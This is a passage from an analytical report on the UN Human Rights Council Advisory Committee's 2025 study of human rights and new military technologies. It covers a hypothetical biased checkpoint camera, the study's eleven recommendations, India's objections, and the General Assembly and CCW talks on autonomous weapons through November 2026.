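The report's reliance on a literature review hardly affects its legal analysis, because interpreting Article 36 does not require fieldwork. It matters a good deal for claims about harm. The report could show that biased software may lead to a wrongful killing, but not how often that happens or whether soldiers without the software make fewer mistakes. A literature review was unlikely to persuade the United States, which had doubted the dangers from the start.

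The report is also imprecise about which standards legally bind companies. The Committee wrote that businesses "must" meet the standards in the UN Guiding Principles, which are non-binding. A company has a legal duty to meet them only where a national law or a contract creates one.

### From design to disposal

The report organises these duties by the stages of a technology's life cycle, from design and development through deployment and use to disposal. The UN Secretary-General also called in 2025 for governance of military AI from design to decommissioning. The practical argument for this approach is that a soldier may unknowingly act on a mistake made in the laboratory.

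As an example, the Committee noted that an AI system might mistake a disabled person's assistive device for a weapon. It gave this risk one sentence, drawing on a study of AI and disability by Gerard Quinn, then the Council's special rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities. The illustration below uses invented details and figures.

A hypothetical camera system warns soldiers at a checkpoint when someone is carrying a rifle. Its training images include very few crutches. In a trial, 10,000 people walk past, of whom 10 carry rifles and 20 use crutches. The system mistakes half the crutches for rifles and gets everyone else right. Its maker can truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy, because the system makes only 10 errors in 10,000, but half of its 20 alarms are false, and all the false alarms are for people on crutches.

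At this stage, the company should assess the effect on human rights under the Guiding Principles. The state must regulate the company and, if it is a party to the Protocol, review any new weapon, means or method of warfare. But the reviewer may see only the 99.9% figure, or the government may decide that a camera with software is not a weapon and skip the review. The Committee wanted tests to cover differences such as age, race and gender, but did not list disability, despite its own example.

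The army then deploys the system, and after an alarm a soldier shoots a man carrying a crutch. Even a correct alarm would not have justified the shooting, because a rifle alone does not make a civilian a lawful target. The soldier and the commander had to do everything feasible to check who the man was. The shooting is easy to attribute to the state because a soldier fired. A criminal conviction is unlikely if the soldier honestly believed the man was a fighter, because the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent.

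The remaining question is whether the state met its duty of due diligence. The Committee named two conditions for responsibility: the state, or whoever else owes the duty, had the means to prevent or stop the violation, and it knew or should have known of the risk. Both conditions seem easy to meet here. The army could have demanded more images of crutches, told soldiers to double-check, or switched the system off. It would also struggle to claim it didn't know of the risk, because Quinn had raised the problem with the Council in 2022.

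But due diligence is a duty of effort, so if the army had tested how the system handled crutches, corrected it and trained its soldiers, it might have met the duty in full even if the man had still died. His family could still argue that the shooting itself was unlawful, but they would need the alarm records and test results, which the army may have classified. The Committee thought that deploying these technologies probably calls for a higher standard of diligence than usual, but did not say how much higher.

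Later the army lends the system to the border police. Stricter policing rules now apply, so the old assessment no longer fits. The Committee wanted continuous assessment for reasons like this. When the army retires the system, the state should prevent unlicensed sales and protect the stored data, which now include pictures of people with visible disabilities. If the state sells the cameras abroad without the record of false alarms, the buyer doesn't get the best warning of the fault, and it becomes harder to prove later that the buyer should have known about it.

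### The gaps the Committee named

The report ended its analysis with the gaps in existing arrangements. Besides the missing international standards and thin national regulation already noted in the February draft, it found that governments lack open military procurement strategies that cover every new technology in the supply chain and set out legal safeguards. In the crutch example, a purchasing contract could have required separate error rates for people with assistive devices, when the army could still refuse the product.

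No international body oversees how states develop, buy and use these technologies, either. Some countries have their own rules, but the Committee found serious weaknesses in how they check on private suppliers. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights has since provided part of the missing guidance for AI in general. A June 2026 report clarifies what human rights law requires of states throughout an AI system's life cycle, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*.

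The last gap is environmental. Military AI uses a lot of energy, and data centres need water for cooling. The equipment requires nickel, cobalt and graphite, and leaves hazardous waste. The Committee linked these effects to the right to a healthy environment and found no adequate global rules or means of enforcement. It did not estimate how much of the damage comes from military use, which is difficult to separate from civilian use when both may rely on the same data centres and mines.

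## What the report recommended, and how states and civil society responded

### The eleven recommendations

The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee ended its 2025 report with eleven recommendations, in paragraphs 83 to 93. Seven are for states, and some of these are also for international organisations. Two are for companies and two for everyone involved. None is legally binding, but the Committee worded some more strongly than others, saying that its readers "must" do some things, "should" do others and "should consider" one. The verbs in the table come from the official Arabic version. The Committee wrote in English, so a translator may have made one or two of them stronger or weaker.

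| Paragraph | For | Verb | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | States | Should | Urgently write national strategies and rules, build strong weapons reviews, and give national human rights institutions more capacity for oversight |
| 84 | States and international organisations | Should; must for autonomous weapons | Bring human rights law into all negotiations on military technology, and into the CCW expert group's talks on autonomous weapons |
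| 85 | States | Should | Form partnerships on security risks and give priority to sharing legal reviews |
| 86 | States and international organisations | Should consider | Adopt binding or other effective measures against technologies that carry a high risk of misuse, abuse or irreparable harm |
| 87 | States | Must | Neither develop nor deploy autonomous weapons unless they operate under meaningful human control |
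| 88 | States | Should; must on who leads | Assess the risks and human rights impact of every type of new military technology, with independent bodies in the lead |
| 89 | States and international organisations | Must | Cooperate on governance and address the effects on poorer states |
| 90 | Companies | Should; must on state rules | Respect human rights, remove bias, reduce secrecy and obey national regulations |
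| 91 | Companies | Must | Carry out human rights due diligence and evaluate technologies and AI models for risks in advance |
| 92 | Everyone | Should | Support research on how these technologies affect human rights |
| 93 | Everyone | Must | Cooperate on responsible development and keep the rules up to date |

The verbs are a poor guide to how much each recommendation demands. In two of the four paragraphs that rely mainly on "must", 89 and 93, the Committee asked for cooperation, which almost any government can claim to be providing. It used its weakest wording in paragraph 86, where it only asked governments to consider measures on mass surveillance and on biotechnology and neurotechnology that threaten people's bodies and minds, especially under coercion. Earlier in the report, by contrast, it had called for a ban on forcing enhancements on soldiers.

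Paragraph 87 contains the most demanding recommendation. The Committee's condition applies from development onwards, whereas the moratoria Heyns proposed in 2013 would have begun with testing. The Committee also wanted clear and binding regulations, but it had not settled what meaningful human control requires. If a weapon picks its own targets and an operator has three seconds to cancel each strike, an army could call that meaningful control, and the paragraph contains no standard for judging the claim.

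In paragraph 88 the Committee asked for assessments of all new military technologies. Its definition includes software that sorts drone footage, so a large army would have many products to assess. National human rights institutions, or similar independent bodies, would have to lead the assessments so that the public has a say. The Committee said states should then use the results to prevent harm and suspend high-risk technologies. Like the audit board that the Digital Rights Alliance had suggested, this proposal depends on outsiders seeing classified test results, and the Committee did not explain how they would get them.

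The same difficulty affects the recommendation that states share their legal reviews, which doesn't say with whom. The Committee was responding to the Australian Human Rights Commission's complaint that outsiders cannot tell whether a review was careful or took place at all. But the recommendation appears in a paragraph about security partnerships, and a government could follow it by sending its reviews to allies and telling the public nothing. Sharing with allies would still help a small army that buys a complicated weapon and lacks the staff to test it.

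The Committee said companies "should" respect human rights, but used the stronger "must" for having a due diligence process to identify, prevent and reduce harm and account for it. Its advice on secrecy was more original. Companies should counter secrecy as far as possible through reporting and independent checks. If classification rules restrict tests for severe risks, they need to coordinate with national authorities before releasing the product. This would at least stop companies from using secrecy as a reason to ignore those risks, although the authority they consult may be part of the government that plans to buy the product.

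The Committee did not recommend a moratorium or the special rapporteur on military technology that two respondents had requested. It set no deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It recommended no procurement strategy, international oversight body or environmental measure, although it had just named all three as gaps. The recommendations also do not mention nuclear weapons, police forces or border guards, although the Committee had originally proposed, in 2022, to study how police and border guards use military technology.

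### The Council's debate of 25 September 2025

The Council discussed the Committee's work on 25 September 2025. Nadia Amal Bernoussi of Morocco, who had helped draft the study and now chaired the Committee, opened and closed the discussion. UN Web TV's *27th Meeting* (2025) lists the other speakers as the European Union, Ghana for the African Group, 20 individual states and seven non-governmental organisations. The states included Morocco, Poland, Brazil, the Republic of Korea, India, Pakistan, Iran and China, and the organisations included Privacy International.

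The dialogue drew a much larger response than the revised draft had in February, when only two governments commented. This is weak evidence of interest in the military study, however, because the dialogue was with the Committee as a whole and speakers could address its other work. The absences are also hard to interpret. The United States and the United Kingdom, which both criticized the request in 2022, are not on the list of speakers, and Russia spoke only in the general debate that followed.

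The European Union's *Joint EU Reply to UNGA Resolution 79/239*, written for a General Assembly process on military AI, had already recalled its "longstanding position" that military use of AI must comply with both humanitarian law and human rights law. Its February statement, *HRC 33rd Advisory Committee* (2025), had also welcomed the Committee's general focus on new technologies.

Poland, an EU member, feared in 2022 that the Council's study would undermine the CCW expert group. The two positions are compatible, because a government can accept that human rights law applies to military AI and still want arms-control diplomats to do the negotiating.

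### India's objection

India disputed the legal points as well as the choice of forum. It objected at the Council's session in 2022 and restated its case in February 2024, December 2024 and September 2025, with its tone softening over those three later statements.

In February 2024, India's Permanent Mission in Geneva told the Committee that the subject lay outside the Council's mandate, that a parallel discussion would harm the CCW experts' work, and that technologies with beneficial uses "should not be stigmatized". Its later *Statement by India at the 32nd session* (2024) omitted the objection about the mandate. India now called the topic "exceedingly broad", repeated its warning about duplication, and asked only that nobody stigmatise the technologies "prematurely".

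The complaints about duplication and stigma had also disappeared by the time of the Council's debate. In its *Statement by India under Agenda Item 5* (Permanent Mission of India, Geneva, 2025), India took note of the report and twice thanked the Committee for its work.

India's central claim hardly changed after the report was finished. India argued that humanitarian law, not human rights law, governs the military use of these technologies. Because humanitarian law balances humanitarian needs against military necessity, it considered a specialised forum such as the CCW better suited to the subject. Its earlier speeches had made requests about a draft, and these had no purpose once the text was final, so the change in its speeches does not mean that the report had persuaded India.

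The United States said in 2022 that humanitarian law takes precedence in war, which leaves room for human rights law wherever the more specialised rules are silent. India's wording goes further and seems to leave no such room. The Committee held that human rights law applies in both peace and war. The General Assembly has since taken a similar view of military AI in resolution 80/58 of 2025, which, as Opinio Juris reports, recognises that both humanitarian law and human rights law apply.

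India's argument is strongest on the moment of attack, where humanitarian law has detailed rules and the CCW has the military expertise. It is much weaker on earlier stages. If an army trains a targeting system on years of intercepted phone calls and face scans from one city, it may collect this data in peacetime, when there is no military necessity to weigh. The residents' right to privacy is the obvious legal limit, and it applies whether or not the army uses the system in a war. Opinio Juris makes the same point about research and procurement, which fall within the ordinary scope of human rights law.

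These earlier stages were also among the Council's reasons for acting. In the draft of resolution 51/22, the UN Human Rights Council (2022) stressed states' duty to promote accountability and legal transparency for data-driven technologies. It also acknowledged continuing discussions on humanitarian law, which a study would not replace.

The Committee also left the subject with the CCW, asking states in paragraph 84 to bring human rights law into the expert group's talks. It made the same request for the UN Disarmament Commission, where a working group was developing "common understandings" on emerging technologies and international security, according to the European Union's *EU Statement* (2024). The Committee's proposals would therefore have kept India's preferred forum, but they conflicted with India's view of which law that forum should apply.

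### What the Council did next

On 6 October 2025 the president of the UN Human Rights Council read out a statement, *Reports of the Advisory Committee* (2025), in which the Council "takes note" of the reports on the Committee's thirty-second and thirty-third sessions and of two research proposals. The session reports record the meetings at which the Committee discussed its drafts, and are separate from the finished study. Taking note of a document also does not mean approving it in UN usage, so the statement does not endorse the study's recommendations.

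The Council adopted 35 resolutions at that session, according to UN Geneva (2025). No follow-up resolution on the study has been confirmed from that session or the next three.

The UN General Assembly noted the Council's request for the study in resolution 79/62, on autonomous weapons. It adopted the resolution in December 2024, seven months before the date of the final report, so the resolution is not evidence of the report's influence. In the same resolution, the Assembly noted "with appreciation" a separate report on autonomous weapons by the Secretary-General.

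### Military AI at the General Assembly

The Assembly matters because it includes every UN member state and can decide by vote, whereas the CCW has 128 parties and needs consensus. The Assembly held its first meeting on autonomous weapons in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. Human Rights Watch (2025) counted officials from 96 countries and reported that dozens of states expressed alarm about removing human control.

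A separate Assembly process covers military AI more widely. In resolution 79/239, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General in 2024 to collect views and write a report. Resolution 80/58 then provided for an exchange in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. The Human Rights Council opened its own session on the first day, according to the Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026).

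The exchange, eleven months after the date of the report, offers a rough test of the Committee's advice in paragraph 84. According to Opinio Juris, most delegations affirmed that human rights law applies to military AI but then made little use of it. They mentioned privacy and freedom of expression in passing and discussed data mainly as a technical input, without asking whether anyone had a legal basis for collecting it. Companies received little attention. Most of the large technology firms in the sector did not take an active part, nor did the United States or Israel.

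This is partly because the UN's disarmament office ran the meeting and most of the speakers it invited were specialists in humanitarian law. At the side events, campaigners and staff of the UN human rights office repeatedly raised the law that the official sessions had neglected. The participants agreed that they should meet again but not on what to do next, and left that decision to the General Assembly's 81st session.

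Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research suggested building on the frameworks that states have already accepted for civilian AI. These include General Assembly resolution 78/265 of 2024, which called on states to refrain from using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. Governments that want human rights law in these talks can therefore cite a General Assembly text, which carries more political weight than the advice of the Advisory Committee's 18 experts.

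Ilia Siatitsa, who had spoken for Privacy International in the Council's debate, co-wrote the Opinio Juris article. It covers several of the Committee's concerns, including the technology's whole life cycle and companies' responsibilities, but does not cite the study.

Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) does not cite the Committee's report either. The organisation agreed with the Committee on meaningful human control and corporate due diligence, but went further. It wanted a treaty that would also ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, even under human control. It called for a moratorium on AI systems for the use of force, including decision-support systems, until international rules and safeguards exist, and for companies to stop supplying such systems in the meantime. It also wanted companies to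 include minimum data protection duties in the licences and usage policies for AI models they provide to armies.

Privacy International sent the Committee its views in 2023, two years before the report. Where the submission and the report agree, either body may have influenced the other, or they may have reached the same position independently.

### The CCW talks of 2025 and 2026

The sponsors of the Council's study remained active in the CCW. At the expert group's session in September 2025, Brazil spoke for 39 parties, including itself, and thanked the chair for the latest revision of the group's text. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) names all six countries that had sponsored resolution 51/22, as well as France, which had announced in 2022 that it would abstain.

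By the group's final session in 2026, 76 states supported a move to treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch reported that 70 of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its membership. The group's final report included a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons and affirmed that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. That affirmation is close to paragraph 87 of the Committee's study, but states had been arguing about human control in the CCW for years before the study.

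The decision fell to the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva, scheduled for 16–20 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Austria and Panama, which had led the negotiations on resolution 51/22, were among seven countries that wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year. The other five were Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting.

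The talks ended just before five on Saturday morning without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final document. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or whether it would be legally binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, described the result as a minimal agreement. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called it "an empty agreement".

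This outcome weakens the practical case for leaving autonomous weapons to the CCW alone. Several governments had warned in 2022 that the Council's study might disrupt the expert group, but Russia objected to treaty negotiations themselves. The Council would not necessarily have done better, since it cannot make binding rules. The new instrument could still become a binding protocol at a later CCW meeting if none of the 128 parties objects.
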